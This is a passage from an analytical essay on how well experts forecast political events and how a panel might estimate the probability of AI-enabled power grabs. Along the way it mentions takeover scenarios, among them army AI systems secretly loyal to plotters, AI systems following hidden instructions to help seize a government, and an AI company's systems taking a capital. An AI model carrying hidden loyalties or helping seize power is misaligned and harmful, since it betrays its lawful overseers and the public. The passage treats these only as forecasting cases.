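Even so, his division of labour has some appeal for forecasting power grabs. A coup scholar may well know which generals dislike the president and how much they would risk to stop him, even if she is a poor judge of whether a plot would succeed. Predicting the outcome is harder. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* points out that history happens only once, so an analyst studying the Syrian civil war can at best compare it with earlier civil wars. For a seizure of power with AI, a modeller has no earlier cases at all. Bueno de Mesquita himself warns that statistical methods do badly at predicting fundamental breaks with the past.

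### Tournaments and intelligence reports

Results were more encouraging in the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered in 2011. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* reports that five university teams answered hundreds of questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. The project won the first two rounds with members who had to forecast on at least 25 questions and update their answers (*Compromising improves forecasting*). Its members were extremely well calibrated. They credited this to training, teamwork and incentives (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*), and to the way the project had chosen them.

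Intelligence analysts have a more uneven record. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports by American analysts with those of an internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on what would happen. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other experienced analysts read them and inferred a probability for each event. On average, the reports' probabilities differed from the actual outcomes by 42 percentage points and the market's by 30.

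Both sources gave probabilities that were generally too high. In the reports, only one of the 29 events with an implied probability of 20% to 40% occurred, and only two of the 22 at around 50%. But four of the 19 events with the lowest implied probabilities also occurred, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast wouldn't have corrected the errors.

Stastny and Lehner also used a calibration index to compare the results with those of earlier studies. To calculate it, researchers group forecasts of similar probability, square the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and average the squares over all the forecasts. The index's square root is roughly the typical gap.

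| Forecasts | Calibration index | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 0.016 | 13 points |
| Tetlock's experts | 0.025 | 16 points |
| American prediction market | 0.047 | 22 points |
| American analysis reports | 0.097 | 31 points |

On this index, Tetlock's experts were only slightly worse than the Canadian analysts. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites the Canadian analysts as evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting. The index doesn't measure how informative the forecasts were.

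The reports did poorly partly because readers had to translate vague phrases like "cannot rule out" into probabilities. For 83 forecasts, at least two people read the same report, and in 22 of those cases the probabilities they inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking experts for probabilities directly.

The reports' reasoning was more useful than their forecasts. Readers gave their own probabilities before and after reading. In 37 cases, a reader's probability moved away from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes were improvements. These readers had apparently learned something from the analysis that the report's own forecast did not reflect.

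Some political forecasters do much better than others partly because their questions are easier. The tournament's questions closed within months, while many of Tetlock's took years. The Canadian analysts were better calibrated on easier questions, and Stastny and Lehner suspect that their own questions were unusually hard. Selection also matters, since Tetlock chose people by profession and the Good Judgment Project tracked its forecasters' skill.

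Feedback may matter even more. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, and they are very well calibrated. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) argues that experts can make useful forecasts when they know the situation well and get good feedback, and that elections meet both conditions. Scholars get much less practice at forecasting coups.

### Forecasts of harm to American democracy

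The closest thing to a scored forecast of a power grab comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that has monitored threats to US democracy since 2017. It regularly surveys academics at American universities and sometimes asks them how likely certain events are. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, which Little wrote with the group, checks which events from four of these surveys had occurred.

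The surveys asked about 82 possible events. Little considered 73 of them unambiguously bad for democracy, and by the time he wrote, it was clear whether 69 of those had happened. One was disputes over an election leading to political violence that killed more than ten people. On average, 254 experts gave a forecast for each event.

The experts gave the 69 events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. In October 2024, just before the presidential election, the figures were 44% and 11%.

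Experts on American politics were the least pessimistic, but they still overstated the risk by almost 20 points. Their Brier score was just under 0.2. Specialists in international relations, political theory and comparative politics scored somewhat worse. People in other subfields or outside political science did worst, scoring only slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

Little also divided the experts into four groups by how highly they rated US democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The quarter who gave the lowest ratings made the most pessimistic forecasts, and they too scored only slightly better than 0.25. The other three quarters were more accurate. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys were also more accurate than those who had completed one or two.

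These differences complicate recruiting a panel on power grabs. Volunteers may be unusually worried, and the most worried experts in this record were the least accurate. Scholars of comparative politics, who know the most about coups abroad, did slightly worse than specialists in the country concerned. But most of the feared events didn't happen during the period behind this ranking, and optimists look skilful in any such period. If the elections had ended in widespread violence, the most pessimistic quarter of experts might have been the most accurate.

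#### What the scores show

Little tried to improve the forecasts in two ways. He took the median of all the experts' answers for each event, and he adjusted for pessimism by looking up how often events with a similar forecast had happened. The table compares his four scores with those of three people who give every event the same probability.

| Forecasts for the 69 events | Brier score |
|---|---|
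| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 0% | 0.22 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

The individual experts barely beat a forecast that none of these events would ever happen. Their median did no better than giving every event a 22% chance, although nobody could have known beforehand that 22% was the right figure. The adjusted median did much better than either, which means that the experts had real knowledge about which events were more likely but put most of the probabilities too high.

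The medians for single events show the same pattern. Forty events had a median below 50%, and only one of them happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Sixteen had a median above 75%, and 13 of those happened. The overall rate of 22% implies that only about one of the 13 events with medians between 50% and 75% happened.

For the rarest events, individual forecasts were closer to the truth. Forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and the events happened 3% of the time. That gap barely affects a Brier score, but it would make a prevention budget proportional to the forecast two-thirds too large.

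"Pessimism" may not be the right word for all of this overestimation. Little wanted to check whether the same experts also overestimated neutral or positive events, but the surveys included too few of them. The probabilities from the American intelligence reports and the prediction market were also too high, although their questions were not chosen for being bad news about democracy. Perhaps people overestimate almost any event that an organiser considers worth asking about. Random errors, which pull low estimates upwards, may also have contributed.

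#### How far to trust the adjustment

The adjustment makes a large difference to some forecasts. Little applied it to nine forecasts from November 2024 that still had no answer when he wrote. It lowered the probability that Donald Trump would create a board to recommend the removal of generals from 70% to 41%. For the removal of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, by the end of June 2025, it lowered the figure from 50% to 14%. (Another of the nine was that Trump would try to stay in power after his term ends in January 2029, which is as close as the list came to an executive coup.)

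But Little fitted the adjustment to the same 69 events on which he scored it, and he doesn't report a test on held-out events. The scores of 0.14 and 0.10 therefore make the adjustment look better than it would on new events, just as performance weights look better on the questions used to set them. He could have fitted the curve to three surveys and tested it on the fourth. The gap was larger in the October 2024 survey than in the surveys as a whole, so a curve fitted to the earlier surveys would probably have corrected its forecasts too little.

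The outcomes are also correlated, as Little acknowledges, so an expert whose probabilities are right can still look badly calibrated. Suppose Trump has a 50% chance of losing an election, and each of ten bad things has an 80% chance of happening if he loses and no chance if he wins. An expert who understands this gives each one a 40% chance. If Trump wins, none of them happens, and she seems to have been far too pessimistic about ten separate events. If he loses, about eight of them happen, and she seems to have been far too optimistic.

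Something like this probably affected the October 2024 figures, since Trump won and his supporters had no defeat to dispute. Little is still reasonably confident that the pessimism isn't due to chance, because the gap is large and appears in every survey. The experts do seem too pessimistic, but the size of their error is much less certain, because 69 events from one country and a handful of election seasons provide far less evidence than 69 independent events would.

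### The dispute over democracy ratings

If political scientists' forecasts are too pessimistic, their ratings of past events may be too. This matters because much of the data on democratic decline comes from these ratings. V-Dem, a large research consortium, had an average of about 11 expert coders per country in the 2010s. An organiser who wanted to know how often elected leaders have dismantled their own democracies would probably start with ratings like these.

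Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that expert ratings of democracy had diverged from more objective measures, which showed less decline. They suggested that modern autocrats might have learned to do damage that objective measures miss, or that the experts might have become gloomier because the media had started to report constantly on threats to democracy. Little and Meng accepted that both could be true, but thought that expert bias probably explained at least some of the difference.

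Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) replied in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* with data from Bright Line Watch, to which most of them belonged. Experts who spent more time in the debate were no gloomier than the rest, although we would expect them to be if exposure to alarming news made experts gloomy. In October 2022, political scientists who posted about US democracy on Twitter at least once a week rated it at 66 out of 100. Those who used Twitter but didn't post regularly about US democracy gave it 68, and those who didn't use Twitter gave it 65.

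The same authors asked experts whether they had worked for V-Dem and had them all rate a selection of countries. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to be coders rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the others did, and those willing to code for V-Dem rated all 13 higher. Experts also rated American democracy about ten points higher than the general public did.

Little reports that Knutsen and colleagues defend V-Dem by arguing that relying on specialists in each country may reduce bias. Little's later results partly support this argument, since specialists in American politics made the best forecasts about America.

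None of this settles the dispute. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues admit that they compared experts with other experts and with the public, so they could not detect a bias shared by the whole profession. Their surveys also began in 2017, after the period when Little and Meng think the problem may have started. Few of the V-Dem coders in the sample had rated the country they specialised in.

The scored forecasts come closer to a test because they are checked against events rather than opinions. They show that experts as a group were too pessimistic about the United States, and that the more pessimistic forecasters rated the country lower. The average rating was 65, compared with 70 among experts whose forecasts were roughly unbiased.

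But Little and Meng's claim is about change over time. Experts who were always five points too gloomy would lower every year's rating equally, which could not create a false decline. Little says he can't tell from his results whether pessimism has grown, because the surveys asked about different events each time. Even if the whole five-point bias had appeared between November 2024 and April 2025, it would explain only about a third of the largest recent fall, when the average rating from Bright Line Watch's experts dropped from 67 to 53.

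In the worst case, the same bias would affect a panel's estimate of the risk of a power grab twice. Pessimistic coders would classify too many leaders as having destroyed a democracy, which would raise the historical rate. Pessimistic panellists would then start from that rate and adjust it upwards.

### Six forecasts that are still open

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch gave 568 political scientists six questions from a Metaculus tournament on threats to US democracy, with the same wording and fine print that Metaculus forecasters saw. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) compares the two groups. It adjusts the experts' medians for past pessimism, much as Little did, and uses the Metaculus forecasts as they stood on 11 August.

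The two groups broadly agreed on most of the questions. The adjusted expert forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections, and the Metaculus forecast was 17%. Forecasts from the two groups and three AI forecasting systems ranged from 2% to 5% that officials would block or remove a candidate for statewide office from the ballot, and from 4% to 11% that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended in 2027–2028.

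The groups disagreed most about whether the president or another executive official will tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 45%, while the adjusted expert figure was between 11% and 24%. This disagreement is important for anyone worried about an executive coup.

Bright Line Watch also asked experts what would happen if each attempt were made. They gave an announced suspension of habeas corpus a 60% chance of taking effect for at least a day, and an order to ignore a court ruling a 43% chance of leaving it unenforced until the next inauguration. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent, they put the chance of charges at 79% and the chance of a conviction by 2030 at 7%. Separating attempts from their results is useful because a figure for "prosecution of opponents"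 could otherwise refer to an announcement, charges or a conviction.

The product of the experts' two probabilities was 39% for an attempt that leads to charges against a leading opponent, and between 1% and 10% for habeas corpus, court orders, refusals to concede and removal from the ballot. Bright Line Watch adjusted only the first probability in each pair for pessimism, because nobody has past results for the second. The group thinks that the experts probably overestimated the second too, and suspects that some people answered as if the attempt were still in doubt instead of assuming it had happened. It also did not adjust the experts' 8% probability that, by 2032, Americans will be unable to vote their leaders out.

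Before the outcomes are known, the comparison can show where informed people disagree, but not who is right. The agreement on most questions is mildly reassuring because Bright Line Watch based its adjustment on past events, not on Metaculus forecasts. Still, both groups follow the same news and could easily share the same mistakes. The Metaculus forecasters also had two more weeks of news to draw on.

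The first outcomes won't help much either in showing which group forecasts better. The questions about concessions and ballots cover the period to the end of 2026, and the experts and the Metaculus forecasters gave such similar answers that neither group can score much better than the other. The question about court orders could stay open until the end of 2028. If an official gives such an order, the result will favour the Metaculus forecasters by between two and four to one, and if nobody does, it will favour the experts by only about one and a half to one.

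## What probabilities have been given for AI-enabled power grabs?

Most forecasts that researchers have scored so far concern elections, court orders and other events that ordinary politics could produce. Experts have also given probabilities for outcomes that sound closer to an AI-enabled power grab, but none of the surveys described below asked for the probability of one. A ministry that wants that number has to work out how each published figure relates to it.

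### Authoritarian states among the largest economies

The nearest figure from a panel that considered AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. At its launch, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. There was no separate group for scholars of coups and democratic breakdown. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

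*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panellists' forecasts of how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian in 2040. The panellists gave these forecasts in the ninth round of questions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit's annual Democracy Index currently classes two of the ten as authoritarian, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number to stay at about two.

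However, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that the number will be four or more, and a 5% chance that it will be five or more. "Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute describes the 25% as the chance that two of today's eight largest democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) become authoritarian.

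#### From a count to a percentage

The panellists forecast a number of countries, and the percentages probably come from quantiles of those forecasts. On cybercrime, the same survey produced a median forecast of $70 billion in losses for 2031 with rapid AI progress, and a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, which is a 75th percentile expressed in words. If the panel answered the question about authoritarian states in the same way, the median expert's 75th percentile was four countries and the 95th percentile was five.

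Quantiles are imprecise for small whole numbers, as they were in Cooke's model. An expert who sees a 30% chance of four or more authoritarian states would give four as her 75th percentile, but an expert who sees a 45% chance could give the same answer. The reported 25% would then be closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the project, has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions, and the figure could become even less precise if a smooth curve is fitted to whole-number answers. The "median expert" is also a composite. The median answers for the 75th and 95th percentiles may come from different people, so perhaps nobody on the panel holds both views.

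Suppose somebody does hold both, and assumes that the ten economies stay the same and that China and Russia remain authoritarian. The number of democracies she should expect to fall is the sum of the chances that at least one falls, at least two fall, at least three fall, and so on. The chance of at least one can't be lower than the chance of at least two, so the sum is at least 25% + 25% + 5%, or 0.55 of a country. That is an average of at least about 7% for each of the eight democracies. If the eight were equally likely to fall and their fates were independent, each would have about a 12% chance of falling, and the chance that at least one falls would be 64%.

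Those figures are high for a group that includes Canada and Germany. According to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for democracy, seven countries changed category on the EIU's index in 2025. Only Angola became authoritarian, and it had not been a democracy before. One year is a small sample, and 2025 was a calm year. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes it as a stabilisation after eight years of falling scores. The experts were also imagining a world with AI systems unlike any that exist today. Still, they might well have given a lower total if they had been required to estimate a separate probability for each of the eight countries.

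#### A rating is not a seizure

According to Our World in Data's *Democracy Index*, the EIU scores each country in five areas: elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. It then classifies the country as a full democracy, flawed democracy, hybrid regime or authoritarian regime. The EIU doesn't record who took power or how.

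A country could fall into the lowest category over 15 years through the actions of several governments and the willing support of millions of voters, without any small group taking control. It could also get there without anyone using AI. If the organisers count whichever economies are the ten largest in 2040, the number could rise because an authoritarian state's economy had overtaken Italy's.

Many power grabs would not change how many of the ten largest economies the EIU calls authoritarian. A president who removed most of the checks on his power but tolerated a weak opposition might leave his country a hybrid regime. If a general used AI to take over Denmark, the count would stay the same because Denmark is not among the ten largest economies. It would also stay the same if he took over China, which the EIU already calls authoritarian. If a company executive secretly controlled an army's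 AI systems, elections could continue and the country might keep its rating for years.

### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show a cause

The difference between the forecast for rapid AI progress and the forecast without that condition does not show that AI would cause democracies to fall. The forecasts are evidence of what the panellists believe, and people who thought AI had no effect at all could have given the same ones. The panellists who gave higher numbers do believe in something like this effect, arguing that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and would widen the range of possible political outcomes.

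Suppose a country has a 50% chance of electing a reckless government and otherwise elects a careful one. A reckless government leaves AI companies alone, which gives rapid AI progress a 60% chance, and it has a 30% chance of destroying the country's democracy whatever happens to AI. Under a careful government, those chances are 20% and 5%. The probability that democracy falls is then 24% if AI progress is rapid and 13% if it isn't. AI does no damage to democracy in this example, and the probabilities differ only because rapid progress is evidence that the government is reckless.

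Bright Line Watch's conditional forecasts from July 2026 have the same difficulty. Its political scientists expected US democracy to rate 49 out of 100 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump wins the 2028 presidential election, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins. Part of the gap presumably reflects what each president would do in office. But Trump's candidate would also be more likely to win if the election were unfair, and in that case democracy would have weakened before the new president did anything.

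The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress, which seems right. For authoritarian states, its summary also compares the middle of the unconditional forecasts with the upper end of the forecasts for rapid progress. The middle could be two in both sets of forecasts even if their upper ends differed greatly. A reader would need the chance of four or more authoritarian states under slow progress to see how much of the 25% depends on AI.

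### The 23% that wasn't a probability

A ministry might try to remove the condition by multiplying the 25% by the probability of rapid progress. LEAP seemed to supply that probability in November 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The product is about 6%.

The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. This is not the probability of rapid progress, just as a party's predicted share of the vote is not its chance of winning.

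Three experts who all expect an average of 23% could disagree completely about the probability that rapid progress will be the most popular choice:

- Alma is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose it and that most of the others will choose moderate progress. She gives it no chance of coming first.
- Boris thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. He gives it a 23% chance.
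- Clara thinks there is a 60% chance that 38% will choose it, with the rest evenly split between the other two, and a 40% chance that nobody will. She gives it a 60% chance.

Readers pointed out the mistake soon after publication, and the institute reworded the result to match the question. Readers also noticed that the closest of the three scenarios can still be a poor description of what happened. If AI in 2030 falls well short of the rapid scenario but has gone far beyond the moderate one, panellists might reasonably choose "rapid" even though many of the things it describes haven't happened.

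The institute sensibly asked about votes, because "rapid progress" is too broad to look up in a statistical table and a panel vote gives the question an answer that the organisers can score. Organisers might be tempted to do the same for power grabs, since people will argue about whether one has happened. They would then have to ask for the probability that most judges will say a power grab has happened, and report it in those words.

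### American leaders whom nobody can vote out

Bright Line Watch's 8% figure covers only the United States and a much nearer date, 2032. Experts divided 100% probability among four descriptions of the US political system in that year. They gave a mean of 8% to the most extreme one, in which elections can't remove the country's leaders and nothing else really limits their power.

The group also counted how many experts gave each description their highest probability. The table shows both results. The last figure in the right-hand column was calculated from the other three.

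| The United States in 2032 | Mean probability | Share of experts who think it most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks | 24% | 17% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% | 53% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 27% | 28% |
| Leaders can't be voted out, no real checks | 8% | about 2% |

Only one expert in 50 thinks this outcome is the most likely, but the mean probability the experts give it is one in 12. The mean is the right figure for a budget. However, a minority of very worried experts may account for much of it, as they would not with a median, and this group of forecasters has been too pessimistic before.

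The description doesn't mention AI, and the experts didn't have to imagine a particular person or method. Some may have pictured a cancelled election, and others a decade of small legal changes. About 1% of the experts already chose this description for the United States in 2026, which suggests that a few had a fairly loose idea of what it means for leaders to face no real checks.

If a US president used AI to disable the courts and tilt elections, but could still in principle lose one, the power grab would fit best under another heading, unfair elections with weak checks. The experts gave that a 27% chance, and 41% of them thought it already described the country in July 2026. So the 8% isn't an upper limit on the chance of an AI-enabled power grab, even for the United States before 2032.

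### One author's judgment, and surveys without probabilities

Davidson has considered AI-enabled coups more directly than either panel, but he is only one author and has argued publicly that the risk deserves more attention. His ranking of the risks is still useful. In his interview with Filan, he considers executive coups rare but "not off the cards at all" even without AI, and he thinks AI makes them "a fair bit more plausible". A head of state usually faces a long struggle against opponents who try to preserve the checks on his power, and having better AI than they do would give him an advantage. He would also no longer have to justify each step with an ideology that a broad coalition can accept.

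"A fair bit more plausible" could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 10%. A panel could help by asking separately for the starting probability and for how much AI multiplies it, because scholars of democratic breakdown have evidence about the starting probability and AI specialists know more about AI's effect.

Davidson also assumes that plotters could succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to them, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Panellists might disagree about this without realising it. An expert who believes that plotters need most of the army, or that the other systems would be designed to resist, should give a much lower probability. Organisers would learn more from asking about this assumption than from collecting another overall figure.

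The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has prepared a closely related survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*. It asks experts how concentrated the strongest AI will be by 2035 and whether companies, armed groups and other non-state actors will gain leverage over states, but it doesn't ask for the probability of a coup. The closest question is about where the failure of institutions to keep up with AI is most likely to cause instability, and one possible answer is "democratic backsliding driven by AI-enabled surveillance or disinformation". If every expert chose that answer, it would show that they consider it more likely than the alternatives, such as unemployment or courts that can't handle AI cases, but not whether they think its probability is 1% or 50%.

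*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot index that scores countries on their exposure to this danger, from 86.2 for Denmark, the least exposed, to 28.6 for China. The ten highest scores all belong to liberal democracies, whose institutions may offer some protection. These scores could help the organiser of an elicitation decide which countries to ask about. They don't show that Denmark is three times safer than China, and they don't give the probability of a power grab in either country.

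### How wording and scales move the answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on forecasting advanced AI, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Framing effects are changes in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. For example, the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers moved from 2047 to 2116 when the definition changed. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, such as the current count of two authoritarian states.

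The probability given for an "AI disaster" can vary widely with the threshold used to define one. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, the median for 2050 was 5% with rapid AI progress and 1% with slow progress.

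Estimates also depend on whether people consider a single event or accumulated harm. The Delphi panel that gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe expected at least two of its 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with $100 billion in losses enough to qualify. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of even one event causing losses on that scale or 50 deaths, over a period that runs 20 years longer. Delphi panellists could add up many small frauds over five years, while LEAP panellists had to imagine a single event. This difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, though it may not explain all of it because the panels had different members.

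Panellists sometimes give ratings even when they can't make sense of the scale. In the same Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to AI systems themselves, which none of their ten areas of harm covered, and told panellists to adapt the definitions for human and civil rights. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how important they thought the risk was. The researchers left this risk out of their main chart, but without the written comments its average would have looked as meaningful as any other.

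#### Percentages and "1 in X"

Online forms that accept only whole percentages also distort very small probabilities. An expert who believes the chance is one in 10,000 has to enter either 0%, which means the event is impossible, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. If ten experts share this belief and half of them round up, their mean is 0.5%, or 50 times what any of them thinks.

Organisers can let experts type decimals. LEAP evidently did, since its median expert gave a 0.08% probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress. But few people have a feel for the difference between 0.08% and 0.008%. Organisers can instead ask for "1 in X" and let the expert fill in X. This makes 1 in 10,000 as easy to write as 1 in 100 and invites comparison with familiar risks. It could also lead experts to give lower probabilities, particularly if the form's examples are lottery wins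 and lightning strikes.

No response scale is neutral when experts estimate the probability of an event they have never had to quantify. Organisers can find out how much the scale matters by asking half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds in the form "1 in X". If the medians are 2% and 1 in 5,000, the organisers should publish both, because the panel has no settled opinion to measure.

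#### Who reads the question

The same words may also mean different things to different people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found only a tiny difference between the medians of its survey and another survey of experts, but far larger differences between its own Asian and North American respondents. A question about "unconstitutional" rule could divide a panel in a similar way, since a lawyer from a country with frequent emergency decrees may not consider one unconstitutional. Organisers can test for this with little effort by giving panellists five or six short scenarios before the survey and asking which of them would count as a power grab.

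### A question that a neutral judge could settle

Strictly worded questions can exclude events very similar to the ones they cover. One question in the LEAP survey was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Many people would call that a government restricting AI, but it didn't count because the models were already public. Anyone who writes a question about power grabs will have to accept near misses like this, and should decide in advance which ones are tolerable.

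Here is one possible draft:

**Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2045, will a group of no more than 100 people take or keep control of the national government of a listed country by unconstitutional means, using AI in at least one of the ways described below?**

1. *Countries.* The list contains the 80 countries that the EIU rated as full or flawed democracies for 2025. It stays the same even if their ratings change.
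2. *Group.* The limit of 100 applies to the people who plan and direct the seizure. Soldiers, officials and voters who follow them don't count towards it.
3. *Control.* The group, or a leader it has chosen, directs the government and the armed forces in the capital for at least 180 days in a row, all of them before the deadline.
4. *Unconstitutional means.* The group removes an elected government by force or the threat of force, stays in office after its legal term ends, delays a required national election by more than a year, or defies a final court order to leave office or hold an election. The judges apply the constitution as it stood on 1 January 2027, with any later amendments that followed its own rules. They ignore rulings by judges whom the group appointed illegally.
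5. *Use of AI.* To carry out the seizure or keep control, the group uses AI systems to operate weapons that take or hold a government site, to replace soldiers or officials who refuse orders, or to disable the lawful government's communications or weapons. It also counts if AI systems follow hidden instructions to help the group.
6. *Judges.* Before the survey begins, the organisers appoint a constitutional lawyer, a scholar of coups and an AI security specialist from three different countries, with substitutes. By the end of 2047, the judges decide by majority whether public evidence makes it more likely than not that all the conditions were met.

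The earlier version of the question was whether the seizure "would have failed without AI". This version is about what the AI systems did, which witnesses and documents can establish. But the answer will be yes for some seizures that would have succeeded without AI.

A few invented cases show where the draft draws its lines:

| Case in a listed country | Answer |
|---|---|
| A general's autonomous drones hold the parliament, and he rules for a year | Yes |
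| A president loses an election, stays for eight months, and uses AI to replace officials who refuse to work for him | Yes |
| An AI company's systems seize the capital, but the army retakes it after three weeks | No |
| A president wins fair elections with the help of AI-written propaganda | No |
| A president cancels elections and uses AI surveillance to find opponents, but human police arrest them | No |

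Anyone who thinks surveillance is the most likely route to an AI-enabled executive coup will object that the draft excludes the last case. Adding surveillance to the fifth condition would include it, but almost every police force may use AI to find people by 2045, in which case nearly any executive coup would qualify. Organisers could ask a second question with the broader condition and compare the answers. The draft also doesn't cover a leader who legally fills the courts with loyalists and keeps holding elections that nobody else can win.

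Panellists should give the probability that the judges will answer yes, taking into account the laws and safeguards they expect governments and companies to adopt. They should also give a separate probability for one named country, because the chance of a power grab in at least one of 80 countries can be much higher than the chance in any one of them. If each country had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance for the whole group would be 7.7%, which readers could easily mistake for the risk in their own country.

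Even careful judges can miss a hidden power grab. A group that secretly controlled an army's AI systems might rule through an obedient president for years, and the judges would answer no. Organisers should therefore also ask each panellist how likely it is that a power grab will happen before the deadline but the judges will be unable to establish it.

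## Does a good record on near events carry over to unprecedented ones?

Suppose a panel's answers to the question drafted above range from 0.1% to 30%. The ministry would probably like to rely on the panellists with the best records. Cooke's performance weights and recruiting superforecasters are two ways to do this. Both rest on the assumption that people who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on the target question.

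Nobody can test whether a good record on near events carries over to AI-enabled power grabs, because there are no outcomes to score. Cross-validation of Cooke's model doesn't test this either, because the held-back questions are of the same kind as those used to set the weights. The best available evidence comes from studies in which the same people made both near and distant forecasts.

### A tournament about human extinction

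In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar and the institute describe four stages, from June to October, in which participants refined their forecasts and reasons in teams. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

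Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, which might tempt forecasters to understate the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses this worry and points out that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller disasters. (A forecaster who correctly predicts a dictatorship may also have trouble collecting.)

On AI, the median superforecaster and the median AI expert were far apart:

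| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views after months of argument. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to embarrass them soon.

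A more charitable explanation for the first finding is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2025. That doesn't explain why the worried participants misjudged other people's views, so Karger and colleagues may well be partly right. But if the two camps expect much the same near future, scoring their short-term forecasts can't show which camp is right about the distant future.

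The groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI will arrive. Hadshar and the institute report that, in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour at low cost exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, and still six times with it.

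### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. So the scores give the ministry no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

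The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also compares each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate.

Accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar long-run answers, so weighting this panel by accuracy would have left its estimate roughly the same, even if skill carries over perfectly. The similarity doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows which long-run estimates are right.

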